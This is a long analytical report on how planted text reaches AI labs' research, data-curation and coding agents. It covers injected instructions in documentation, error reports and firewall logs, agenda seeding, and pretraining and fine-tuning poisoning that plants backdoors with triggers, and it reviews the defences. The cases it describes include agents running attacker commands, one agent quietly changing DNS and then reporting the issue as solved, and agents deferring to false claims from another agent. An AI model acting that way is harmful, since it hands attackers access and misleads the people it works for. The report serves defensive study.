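A lab's agent is more likely to read a paper to summarise or replicate it than to review it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues, without testing either claim, that an instruction in a paper could bias a literature summary and that one in a dataset's README could make an agent silently drop inconvenient rows. There appears to be no public test of a replication agent on a deliberately altered paper. A wrong value in a paper's method might be more dangerous than a hidden command, because a replication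 agent is supposed to follow the method. But its results would then probably not match the paper's, and somebody might investigate.

### Documentation

An attacker can predict an agent's visits to documentation more easily than its visits to most other web pages. An agent that uses a library will probably look up how it works, and there is often just one official site. The attacker must get text onto that site but doesn't have to outrank other sites in search results. They could add text by maintaining the library, taking over a maintainer's account, or getting a small correction accepted.

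Agents also tend to follow instructions in documentation. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) tested instructions planted in README files and found that agents treated the files as trusted guidance. The attacks worked about equally well wherever the instruction appeared in the file. The agents also followed links in a README to other pages and ran what they found there without asking the user. An attacker who can add one link to a popular project's documentation could therefore keep the harmful content on a separate site, much as 0DIN's repository kept its command in a DNS record.

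*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* notes that GitHub removes styling that would hide text in a README, while package registries and documentation sites apply it. A sentence visible on GitHub may therefore be hidden on the project's documentation page, where a developer is more likely to check it. An agent that reads the original file gets the sentence regardless of how either site displays it.

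Some agents get documentation from a server that collects it for many libraries. The agent asks about a function, and the server returns the matching passages. This spares the agent a web search, but the lab has to trust the server's operator as well as the library's maintainers, who write the text. The operator decides which version to return and could alter it for one customer. Luo and colleagues put attackers who control tool servers or search services in a separate category, and none of the 34 studies they reviewed tests such an attacker. Labs haven't said whether their internal agents use documentation servers.

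### Misleading an agent without giving it instructions

Johann Rehberger's August 2026 attack on Claude Code used a malicious file rather than instructions to the model. The agent downloaded an archive from a website and ran Python code that imports the standard module `base64`, which in turn imports `struct`. Python looks in the program's own folder first, so it loaded a malicious `struct.py` that came from the archive. Every command the agent chose would have been safe in an ordinary folder. Willison calls this a "confused environment" attack.

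Rehberger says the attack worked 80 percent of the time with Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. In a few runs Claude detected the malware and tried to shut it down, but the auto mode classifier, which had allowed the malware to start, blocked the command. A filter that looks for instructions in web pages would have found nothing to remove.

False information can mislead an agent's research in a similar way. Luo and colleagues tested an attack they call *agenda seeding*, in which a planted page introduces an invented measure of quality. For example, an agent comparing data-loading libraries might read that experts judge them by a "recovery score", add the score to its plan and search for each library's result. Only the attacker's pages report any. In 3,520 simulated research runs, the attack made the attacker's choice the top recommendation in 16 to 28 percent of reports. Ordinary prompt injection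 and pages optimised for AI search had almost no effect with the same resources.

Neither detecting injections nor keeping the agent's searches close to the original question stopped agenda seeding. Telling the agent to verify what it read helped but made the reports less useful. The researchers' own defence, which labels where each idea came from, kept the reports useful but failed when the attacker spread the invented measure across several sites. The experiment ran in an offline sandbox, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to get the attacker's pages into real search results.

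In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted authoritative-looking documents that supported false conclusions. Models that checked the documents directly identified them as misleading, but research agents, including Google's Gemini Deep Research, could still adopt the conclusions over a long investigation. Defences applied before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Zhu and colleagues suggest checking evidence each time it enters the agent's notes, as well as in the final report.

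An attacker can also plant false data. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) describes an attacker who alters a public dataset and uploads it for a research agent to find. The agent analyses the data correctly but reaches the wrong conclusion. All of these attacks are likely to harm a lab by leading it to make a poor decision, such as adopting an inferior method or a library that the attacker controls. A colleague who reads the agent's report would find that its citations support its claims.

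### Allowed sites, cached copies and readers without tools

A list of allowed domains limits where an agent can send data, which is why Clinton values it highly. It is less useful for deciding what the agent can safely read, because strangers write most of what is on GitHub, arXiv and Wikipedia, which are among the most useful sites for AI research. A strict list also excludes the personal blogs and small project sites where a new method or an obscure fix may first appear.

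A lab could go further and remove all pages that users can write on. Zhang and colleagues found that this blocked their attack but made the reports worse. Programming work would suffer especially, since the discussion that helped the agent in the invented repair example was on such a page. Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect planted text in what the agent read and in the finished reports, but simple detectors weren't reliable enough.

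An agent that uses cached copies reads a stored version of each page and never contacts the site. It can't leak a secret in a web address, because no request reaches the attacker's server. If a general crawler made the copy, the attacker also couldn't serve the lab's agent a special version. An internal cache also improves privacy. Luo and colleagues point out that search providers can see every query an agent sends, and a lab's queries could reveal what it is working on.

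A lab's stored copies go out of date, and a researcher may want a paper from this morning or the documentation for a version released yesterday. Waiting before using new pages also protects less than waiting before installing new packages, where others usually find malware within days. In Khodayari's study, 65.8 percent of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. If an attacker's document gets into the store, every agent that searches the store can retrieve it. *FORGE* treats a poisoned document store and the open web as separate entry points.

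A lab can also have a second model, with no tools or access to private files, read the page and pass a summary to the agent that does the work. If the page contains an instruction to run a command, the model reading it can't run the command. But the summary may repeat the instruction to the agent. Willison describes a case from July 2026 in which Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document, and Microsoft's Copilot copied them into a new document it was drafting from the first.

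The lab can reduce this risk by letting the reader return only fixed items, such as a version number or a yes or no. This works for narrow questions, such as whether a library supports a certain file format. It doesn't work well for a literature review, where the agent needs the argument, or for a repair, where it needs the exact command from the documentation. That command may be the harmful part, and a faithful reader would pass it on. Agenda seeding also gets through, because an accurate summary of the planted page includes the invented measure.

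These drawbacks differ enough between jobs that a single rule for all agents would be too loose for some and too strict for others. An agent that surveys the literature can read widely if it has no shell and no access to private code, though its conclusions still need checking. An agent that edits training code could work from cached documentation and a short list of approved sites, and ask a person when it needs something else. That would slow down work like the repair in the invented example, where the agent found its answer in a thread nobody would have thought to approve in advance.

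## Scraped data read by data-curation agents

A research agent may open a few hundred pages to answer one question, but a lab collects billions of pages to train a model. People can read only a tiny sample of them, so programs and models do most of the sorting. A *curation agent* is a model or agent that filters, labels, cleans or inspects data meant for training or evaluation.

Planted text can mislead the curation agent into keeping a bad page, dropping a good one or running a command. It can also get through curation into the training set and change how the next model behaves. An attacker would write different text for each purpose, because an instruction to delete files does little harm as one sentence in a huge training set, and a false claim about a product doesn't tell the agent to do anything.

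### How models prepare training data

Open projects publish more about data curation than labs do. The Allen Institute for AI released the tools behind Dolma 3, the training collection for its Olmo 3 models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran web pages through those tools step by step in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. A program first extracts plain text from each page. Simple rules then discard pages that are too short or repetitive, or whose address is on a blocklist. One classifier keeps pages that are probably in English, another labels the topic, and a third scores quality against a threshold that depends on the topic. The language and quality classifiers use fastText, which scores a text by the words in it and can't follow instructions.

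Other pipelines use full language models. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, a 2025 paper on cleaning web text, describes AskLLM, a method that shows each document to a language model and asks whether it is noise. Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. Researchers also use models to judge other models' answers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o decide whether another model had complied with a harmful request or refused it.

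A few jobs require more than a verdict on the data, such as finding out why a scraper returns empty pages or looking into a batch of odd samples. Turning a public repository into a training task also requires installing the project and getting its tests to run. A coding agent with a shell can do this work. Labs probably use their agents this way, but this is an inference from the fact that agents already write most of Anthropic's code. Anthropic's February risk report mentions automatic filtering and manual spot checks, which is consistent with agents doing some of the work or none of it. The evidence on this route comes from open pipelines, a recruiting company and models trained for experiments, so it shows only indirectly what could happen to a lab's own curation agents.

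### What a misled curator can do

Suppose a page contains a hidden request for a top quality score. The request adds a few words to fastText's input, which may move the score slightly. A language model might obey the request and return the top score, letting one bad page into the data. If the surrounding software accepts only the expected labels, the request can do no further damage. GitHub's template for summarising issues lacked that check. Its model had no tools, but the workflow pasted the model's answer into a shell command.

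An agent with a shell can also run a program, read any keys on the machine, or edit the filter it was asked to inspect. A changed filtering rule affects every page in the crawl, not just one as a wrong label does.

Agents that build training tasks from repositories are the most exposed, because they run setup steps written by strangers. The 0DIN repository and the altered geopy library could both be used to attack such an agent. A lab that wants thousands of tasks is also unlikely to have a person check each repository first. If a hostile repository is accepted, its code may run again whenever a model trains on the task.

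### Following the injections in a billion pages

At a rate of 13 injections per million pages, a billion pages would contain about 13,000. The rate is based on the study by Khodayari and colleagues and is somewhat too high for an ordinary crawl. In one possible pipeline, a program extracts the text, a model without tools reads every page, and an agent with a shell opens only the pages that the model flags as odd.

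Extraction removes most of the injections, because about 70 percent of those in the study were in server headers, comments, metadata or structured data, which normally don't count as page text. That leaves about 3,900. The table applies the study's other rates to these, and its lower and higher figures are for different kinds of model.

| Stage | Injections | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| In the crawl | 13,000 | 13 per million pages |
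| In the extracted text | 3,900 | 30 percent were in the body of the page |
| Obeyed by the model that reads every page | 150 to 310 | 3.9 percent for all models on plain text, 8 percent for small ones |
| Flagged by that model and opened by the agent | 190 to 980 | Small models pointed out 4.8 percent, closed commercial models 25.1 percent |
| Opened by the agent and containing a destructive command | 2 to 10 | About 1 percent of injections contained one |

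A few hundred wrong labels in a billion would make no difference to the training set. Many wouldn't count as labels, since the most common injection is a request for random numbers. If the agent obeyed 3.9 percent of the destructive commands it read, it would run at most about one every three crawls.

These figures are rough. Khodayari and colleagues asked models to summarise pages, and an agent investigating a fault might behave differently. Their sample may have included injections in headers, which plain text leaves out, so the models may obey a higher share of the injections they actually see. Flagging a page also doesn't make it safe, because in six runs a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

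The agent handles only a small share of the pages, but injections can be far more common in that share. If the model flags 100,000 pages for all reasons, up to 1 percent of them contain an injection, compared with about four per million in the extracted text. An attacker can also try to get a page flagged by writing it so that it breaks a scraper or comes out garbled. An agent debugging the scraper would probably open the original page, including the headers and comments that extraction had removed. The background rate can't be used to estimate the risk of such an attack, because it mostly counts injections that site owners addressed to any crawler.

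### Resumes written for a model to judge

Job applicants have a stronger motive than most site owners to hide instructions for a model, because they know that a model may score their resume and they benefit from a high score. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1 percent of 196,682 real resumes from the recruiting company hireEZ contained hidden text meant to influence automated screening.

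More than 90 percent of these resumes contained no instruction. The applicants hid lists of skills, phrases from the job advertisement or invented experience, often in white or tiny type. The practice predates screening by language models. It appeared in 0.6 to 0.8 percent of resumes in one of the two collections between 2019 and 2023, rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 percent in late 2025. The study's percentages imply that about 140 resumes contained an instruction. That is roughly 700 per million, or about 50 times the rate on the web. The study counted attempts, so it doesn't show how many applicants benefited.

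General-purpose injection detectors did badly on this material. In a test on 10,000 resumes, of which 100 were manipulated, two detectors caught seven and five. A third caught 87 but also flagged nearly all the unmanipulated resumes. Zhang and colleagues had more success by checking how the text looked. Their rules compare the text's colour with its background and look for type too small to read. Only about 2 percent of resumes go on to a language model, which classifies the suspicious excerpts as malicious or benign. The team estimates that 86 percent of the resumes this method flagged were manipulated. The test set came from resumes that the team's own detectors had already flagged, so it favoured their approach.

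Their method would cost about $20 in model fees for all the resumes. Having a model compare every full resume with an image of it was slightly more precise but would cost $2,680. At the same prices, a billion documents would cost about $100,000 with the first method and $13 million with the second. The first method would also need a lot of computing time to check how each page looks. A lab could afford the cheaper method for web pages, but that method would miss anything written in plain view, such as a page filled with features that a quality classifier scores highly, which needs no hidden text or instructions to influence the result.

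Tests of ICML's hidden phrases and of GPT-5.6 Luna showed that instructions can work on judges too, at least when the request suits the task. *ResumeShield*, a benchmark from September 2026, proposes keeping an applicant's text in a separate channel from the recruiter's instructions. Its resumes and attacks are synthetic, so it can't show how well the separation would work against real applicants.

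### From a web comment to the training set

Planted text can reach the training set without misleading a curator. Carlini and colleagues described two ways this could happen in 2023. Some datasets were lists of web addresses, and each user downloaded the pages separately. An attacker could buy an expired domain on the list and serve new content to everyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards. An attacker could also time a Wikipedia edit so that a dataset's snapshot included the change before an editor removed it.

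Graf and colleagues note that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, while Common Crawl supplies 97 percent. They studied comment sections instead of Wikipedia, since these let strangers add text to many kinds of sites. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced the comments on stored pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words.

Comment sections appeared on 3.4 percent of 181,857 sampled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13 percent chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a random page gets it into the training set. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a comment can pass because the article above it is high quality.

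An attacker who wanted 250 planted documents in the set would therefore have to try about 190,000 random pages. Choosing only pages with comment sections would cut that to about 6,300. The true number is probably higher, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on the live web, where some sites require an account or block automated posts. A lab's private filters may also be stricter than Dolma 3's.

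In the same study, having a model rewrite the text removed crude poisoning attacks, such as text meant to make a model produce nonsense, but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. A rewriting model is supposed to preserve what a page claims, so there is no obvious reason it would drop a false statement written in ordinary prose.

### How much poison a model needs

The figure of 250 documents comes from Souly and colleagues, who reported in October 2025 on 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained the models from scratch on text that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made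 up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The new result undermined that assumption for attacks that make a model produce gibberish, but that behavior is easy to teach and of little use to a spy.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent run an attacker's command by poisoning its pretraining data. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then trained each on clean data to work as an agent in a shell. The poisoned documents looked like changelogs, forum answers and notes on code changes, and they described downloading and running a certain script as routine when a file path contained "anthropic".

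When these documents made up 0.1 percent of the text, the largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 percent of requests that mentioned such a path. It never produced the command on a standard set of ordinary shell tasks, and its benchmark scores matched those of a clean model. This trigger suits targeted attacks because the lab's own machines could supply it. The documents would be hard to filter out because they read like normal technical writing. Poisoned sample conversations were easier to spot and had a success rate of only 3.2 percent.

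The main reason for doubt is the dose. By the paper's figures, 0.1 percent came to about 500,000 documents. At the inclusion rate for comments, an attacker would have to try posting on nearly 400 million random pages to reach that number. Hu and colleagues also tested 2,500 documents, but with a different trigger, a rare string of characters that the attacker must get the agent to read. In a single training run, this produced an agent that gave the command for 1.4 percent of requests. They didn't test the file-path trigger at that dose, so the minimum number of documents it needs is not yet known.

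The studies disagree about whether larger models are safer. In the agent experiment, success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1 percent for the smallest model to 92.7 percent for the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with a planted preference for one brand over another, which nearly disappeared from their largest models (up to 1.3 billion parameters) after clean instruction training. One possible reason for the difference is that ordinary instruction training covers general opinions but almost never includes the attacker's trigger, so it does not remove the triggered rule. All these models are far smaller than a lab's best models.

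Clean training afterwards doesn't reliably remove poison either. Souly and colleagues found that clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German. Training on human preferences left the agent's backdoor almost unchanged, but *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that such training switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. That backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, which the preference data taught it to refuse. A developer who doesn't know what the poison does can't choose training that would remove it.

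### Data suppliers and dataset hosts

Labs also fine-tune models on smaller sets of examples that teach them how to answer, refuse or use tools. Hu and colleagues assume that this data is safe because developers usually prepare it privately. But Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply it, and that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor. They say the practicality of such an attack is less well studied, and their own experiments start with poisoned examples already in the data.

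A supplier wouldn't need to contribute many poisoned examples. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, altering 2 percent of 4,500 refusal examples, or about 90, made the model comply with over 90 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Adding clean data may not prevent this. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) taught models to answer someone called Michael in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the effect appeared at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples, and at its peak the model answered in German 42 to 62 percent of the time. Using fewer poisoned examples was less reliable. Among 100,000 clean examples, one model learned the behaviour from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400.

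Infiltrating a contractor takes more effort than posting comments, but it lets the attacker target a particular customer and gives a much better chance of getting the text into the data. A lab can respond by recording who supplied each example and comparing workers' answers on the same task. It could also leave a supplier's data out of one training run to see what changes, but that only helps if the lab tests for the behaviour the attacker's text affects.

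Untrusted text can also arrive through public dataset hosts. Hu and colleagues built their agent using public datasets, including a set of coding examples from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and data. An attacker who took over a publisher's account could change the files for everyone who downloads them. Pinning a version would keep out such changes, with the same limits as for software packages. An agent that inspects the dataset may also read a planted README or a strange row of data. Labs have reason to use public datasets, but it is an inference that their curation agents have shell access when they open them.

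### Reading in bulk without tools

A model that reads data in bulk can work without tools, private files or free-form answers. It can read each page separately, so that an instruction on one page can't affect the label on another. Ordinary software then checks that the answer is on a short list of permitted labels. Text on a page can still cause the model to mislabel that page, but it can't make the model run commands. This setup suits scoring and labelling better than research, because a curator usually needs only the label.

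The agent with the shell can work mostly from counts. For example, if a count shows that 40,000 pages from one site came out empty, the agent could correct the scraper. To do that, it needs a page's structure more than its words, so a program could replace the words with filler before the agent reads the page. If the agent has to read real samples, it can use a temporary machine with no keys, no network access and a read-only copy of the data. A person should review any change it proposes to a filter, since the change will apply to the whole crawl.

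A model that rewrites pages can't be restricted to outputting labels, because its text goes into the training set. A lab could remove injected instructions before the rewriting model sees them. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) trains a small model to delete injections and copy everything else. In early experiments, the filter sometimes deleted the injection and then invented an ending instead of copying the rest. To discourage this, the developers added training examples that stop abruptly. In a training pipeline, such an error would put made-up text into the data under the original author's name.

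Planted claims contain no instructions that could be deleted, so they need a different defence. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to find newly added text. These checks don't require a model to judge the content, but they would also remove useful discussion.

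None of this helps much with repositories that a lab wants to turn into training tasks. The agent has to install the project and run its tests, and a label can't replace that. The lab therefore depends on the sandbox, both when the agent builds the task and each time a model trains on it.

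## Outside text that arrives through internal chat, error reports and notes

When an agent opens a web page, the harness tags the text as a tool result. The tag records how the text reached the agent, but not who first wrote it. If an employee copies a sentence from the page into the company's chat, an agent that reads the chat receives it as a message from the employee.

Suppose a customer emails a lab about a failing upload and suggests a command that fixes it. A support agent summarises the email in a ticket and lists the command as a known workaround. An engineer pastes the ticket into a chat thread and asks a coding agent to deal with it. The coding agent runs the command and records in its notes for later sessions that the command fixes failed uploads. Although nobody tried to hide where the command came from, the coding agent got it from an engineer rather than from the customer's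 email, and next week's agent will find it in the project's own notes.

### A test attack in Anthropic's Slack

In 2026, after the February exercise in which an emailed prompt got Claude Code to send out an employee's cloud credentials, Anthropic staff shared the working prompt in the company's internal Slack chat to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. According to Anthropic, staff then added a canary string (a distinctive piece of text) to the thread so they would notice if anything picked up the prompt.

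Anthropic doesn't report that any agent followed the prompt, so this is a documented exposure, not a successful attack. The surrounding discussion would have helped a model recognise the prompt as an attack. An engineer who pastes a harmful line from a bug report, believing it to be a fix, gives the model no such warning.

The canary string could reveal an agent that copied the thread, but it would probably miss one that summarised the thread in its own words or followed the instructions without repeating the string.

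### What the labs' chat agents read

Agents at Anthropic receive much of their work through chat. Anthropic (2026) says that its Slack agent, whose public version is called Claude Tag, opens roughly 65 percent of the company's pull requests and works in channels for engineering, sales, support and data science. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes staff using it to compile weekly reports of issues. If customers reported some of those issues, their words could reach colleagues and other agents in a report that Claude wrote. Claude Tag can also follow a conversation and decide when to join in, based partly on its memory and standing instructions.

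An earlier version of Claude for Slack gathered every message in a thread when somebody tagged it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude may follow directions in those messages and advises people to use it only in trusted conversations. Claude Tag has stricter defaults. It stays off in channels that include a guest or are shared with another company unless an administrator allows it, and in shared channels it then has limited access. A company can also restrict who may start Claude, and the security company Tenable notes that Claude then treats other people's messages in a thread as untrusted.

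These settings depend on who posted a message or who is in the channel, so they don't help when a trusted colleague posts a stranger's text.

Outside tests of Claude Tag have produced different results. Pluto Security planted instructions in Slack messages, GitHub issues and project documentation, and Claude followed none of them. Tego AI (2026) reported in a press release that Claude answered automated messages that merely contained the characters "@Claude", and that messages from a bot got it to fetch internal information, post it in Slack and delete the original. Both companies may be right, because Pluto's text apparently reached Claude as material to read, while Tego's looked like somebody addressing Claude directly, so Claude may have treated it as a request. Many companies have bots that post alerts, form submissions or news items in their channels, and outsiders can influence what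 those bots post.

OpenAI has an internal agent with similar reach. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a tool that answers employees' questions about the company's data. More than 3,500 people use it across engineering, product and research. The agent can search the web and reads Slack, Google Docs and Notion, a shared note-taking service. OpenAI stores the internal documents in a searchable index with permissions that control who may read each one. The post doesn't mention any record of whether an outsider wrote part of a document.

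When a user corrects the agent or it discovers something about the data, it also offers to save the point to memory, either for that user or for everyone. Most of these notes are presumably about things like which table to use, but a false statement that a user accepted into the shared memory could affect colleagues' answers long afterwards. Staff can also query the agent from Codex, so a coding agent could receive the false statement as an answer from an internal tool.

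An attacker would gain less from this agent than from one that can change code. This agent can read only the tables that the user is already allowed to read, and it links its answers to the query results so people can check them. The more likely harm is a wrong analysis. The post describes no attack, and the path from a web page to the shared memory is an inference from the features it lists.

### Services that accept text from the public

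Some of a company's internal systems exist to collect text from strangers. A crash report comes from software on a user's device, and the user can alter what it sends. Anyone can write to a support address or fill in a feedback form. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders to describe flaws, and a report about prompt injection will often include a working attack as proof. An agent that sorted these reports would read attacks designed for agents like itself. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged describes several rounds of such findings, for which Anthropic paid him.

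Agents reach these systems through *connectors*, programs that let a model query another service. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Anthropic lists Claude Tag connectors for Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar, for customer records in HubSpot, and for summaries of recorded calls in Gong. Through Gong, something a customer says in a meeting could reach an agent as text in a company summary.

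A lab can review a connector's code as it would a plugin's, but the review doesn't cover the data that later passes through the connector. Anthropic's engineers give the example of a GitHub connector that passes its malware checks and then loads a poisoned README. They also warn that the operator of a hosted connector can change how it behaves after a company has approved it.

### Fake error reports

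In June 2026 the security company Tenet Security showed how an outsider could exploit a connector to Sentry, a service that collects errors from websites and apps. A site's public code contains a key that lets visitors' browsers send error reports, so anyone can copy the key and send their own.

*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the attack. The attacker finds the target's key and submits a fake error report. The report contains a "resolution" with a command in it, and formatting that the connector displays in the same style as Sentry's own advice. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetches the report through the connector and runs the command with the developer's permissions. In Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), the command installs an attacker-controlled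 npm package that can collect cloud keys and GitHub credentials.

Tenet says the attack worked 85 percent of the time across agents that included Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the command even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. They may not have applied that rule to an error report because it came from the company's own monitoring tool and looked like Sentry's guidance.

It is hard to tell how many organisations were vulnerable. Tenet found 2,388 with keys that would accept a fake report, but that figure doesn't show how many let agents read Sentry. Tenet's post counts more than 100 agents that acted on planted errors in "controlled testing", whereas SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that assistants at more than 100 companies did so. Tenet sells protection for agents, so it benefits from alarming numbers. The mechanism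 is still credible, since Khan's issue title worked in much the same way.

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry added a filter for one string but called a fix at the root "technically not defensible". Sentry has a point, because a service that takes errors from any visitor's browser can't easily tell a real crash from an invented one. But its connector could at least label the parts of a report that came from outside, so the harness could treat them differently.

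The attack is also easy to aim at a particular organisation. Each key belongs to one organisation's project, so the report goes to the people and agents who maintain that software. At a lab, those would probably be the engineers responsible for a website or app. Whether the attacker could then get to research code depends on what else the engineer's machine can access.

### Firewall logs and one agent's advice to another

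In August 2026 Tenet extended the idea to logs and alerts. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes an attack through Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic for other sites. The attacker sends a request that Cloudflare's firewall is sure to block and record word for word. When an analyst asks an agent to review the event, the agent reads the attacker's instructions in the log, changes the target company's DNS settings to point to the attacker's domain, and reports the problem as solved. Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code.

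This research casts doubt on one of Anthropic's assessments. Clinton lists no untrusted content for the company's incident agent. That is right only if the production logs leave out text from users' requests and staff don't paste outside text into the chat the agent reads. Anthropic hasn't said what its logs record, and the Slack episode shows that staff can put attack text in chat without meaning harm.

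Tenet also attacked Seer, Sentry's own AI agent. Seer read a fabricated error report and presented the attacker's fix as its own recommendation. A coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the attacker's code, though it might have treated the same text as suspicious in a stranger's report.

Anthropic's engineers warn about misplaced trust between agents. In *They’ll Verify. They Just Won’t Act*, Sidot (2026) found that agents later in a chain often deferred to a false claim of internal approval that came with an outsider's request.

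An attacker may also be able to make the effect last. Tenet's researchers say they could leave backdoors in an agent's configuration, memory and tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. Deleting the original log entry would not remove the backdoors.

### Keeping track of where text came from

The obvious remedy is to mark outside text when it arrives and keep the mark on everything made from it. Ordinary software can do this with *taint tracking*. A program marks untrusted input, copies the mark to each value it computes from that input, and keeps marked values out of sensitive operations, such as running a command. This works because the program can follow each value from one operation to the next.

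A language model reads its whole context and writes new text instead of passing values along in this way. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes three ways outside text can still influence an action. The model may copy or paraphrase the text. The text may affect a decision without any of its content appearing in the result, as when a false claim that one library is abandoned leads the agent to install another. Or the agent may save something from the text and use it in a later session, when the original is no longer in its context. The paper proposes NeuroTaint, a system for tracing all three. Influence on a decision is probably the hardest to trace, because no words carry over from the planted text to the command.

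A simpler harness could mark everything a model writes after it has read any outside text, so that summarizing the text would not remove the mark. But in the repair example, the agent read outside text soon after it started, so almost all of its output would be marked, including the correct fix. If a person had to approve each marked action, they would soon stop reading the requests carefully. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts.

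The marks would also have to stay with text when it moves between systems. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) argues that the marks must persist across sessions and that every action should trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. An authenticated user can still pass on someone else's words, as the employee in Anthropic's exercise did. The rule would catch a command in an error report that an agent fetched, but it could miss the same command if an engineer pasted it into a request.

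*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording the sender of each message between agents, the evidence it cites, the task it hands over and whether anyone has verified its claim. Such a record could have shown the coding agent in Tenet's test that Seer's advice rested on a report from the public. The harness would have to create the record, because a model that had accepted the attacker's story might describe the evidence wrongly.

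Even without perfect tracking, a lab could label whole systems by who can write to them. Anything from the error monitor or the support inbox would then count as public text, even though it arrives through an internal connector. As with web pages, an agent without a shell could read such a system and pass on only a few fixed fields, such as the file and line where a crash occurred. This would be less convenient for the engineer, since the useful part of a bug report is often its free text.

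Pasted text would still reach the agent unmarked. If staff linked to the original report instead, the harness could fetch it with its mark intact, but people in a hurry will keep pasting. Labs therefore still need to limit what the agent can do. A record of what the agent read would also help investigators afterwards, because an ordinary log of a hijacked agent shows only a successful, authorised request, as Anthropic's engineers point out.

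## How often current models act on planted instructions

In tests published in 2026, agents carried out planted instructions in anywhere from zero to about 95 percent of attempts. This share, called the *attack success rate*, varies because both the models and the tests differ. It depends on who wrote the instruction, how many tries they had, what the agent was doing when it read the text, and which safeguards surrounded the model.

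The rate at which models act on planted instructions is usually measured only in cases where the agent reads them. For the browser test in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic selected environments where the agent always sees the attack. An attacker on the open web would succeed less often, since many agents would never open the page containing the attack.

An agent that refused to work on any bug report would never act on a planted instruction, so a low rate doesn't show that an agent did its job. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, which hides instructions in issue descriptions, code comments and READMEs, therefore scores agents separately on resisting the instruction, fixing the bug and detecting the attack.

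### Developers' own figures

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1 percent of single attempts, and in 5 to 6 percent of cases when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. The figures come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic has since stopped using the benchmark because its models' scores were too close to perfect to show differences between them.

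The replacement benchmark is harder. Gray Swan built it with the British and American government institutes for AI safety and several developers. Participants in a competition wrote attacks for 28 scenarios, and the benchmark keeps 1,130 that transferred well from one model to another. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, 16.5 percent against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9 percent against the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had safeguards, so this difference didn't favour Claude. Anthropic warns that its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because the participants had attacked that model directly.

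The same card gives results for three *surfaces*, the kinds of environment an agent works in. In the table, the percentage is the share of all attack attempts that succeeded, and the number in brackets is how many scenarios had at least one successful attack. The models used extended thinking.

| Surface | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (40 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23) | 2.09% (15) |
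| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Computer use (14 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7) | 5.11% (8) |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Browser (129 scenarios, 10 attempts each) | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81) | 0.08% (1) |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

For coding and computer use, the safeguard is a set of *probes* that inspect each tool result for text that looks like an injected instruction. The browser test used auto mode, which adds the classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack must get past both. For Opus 4.8, these safeguards reduced the success rate of browser attacks from almost a third of attempts to one in 1,290.

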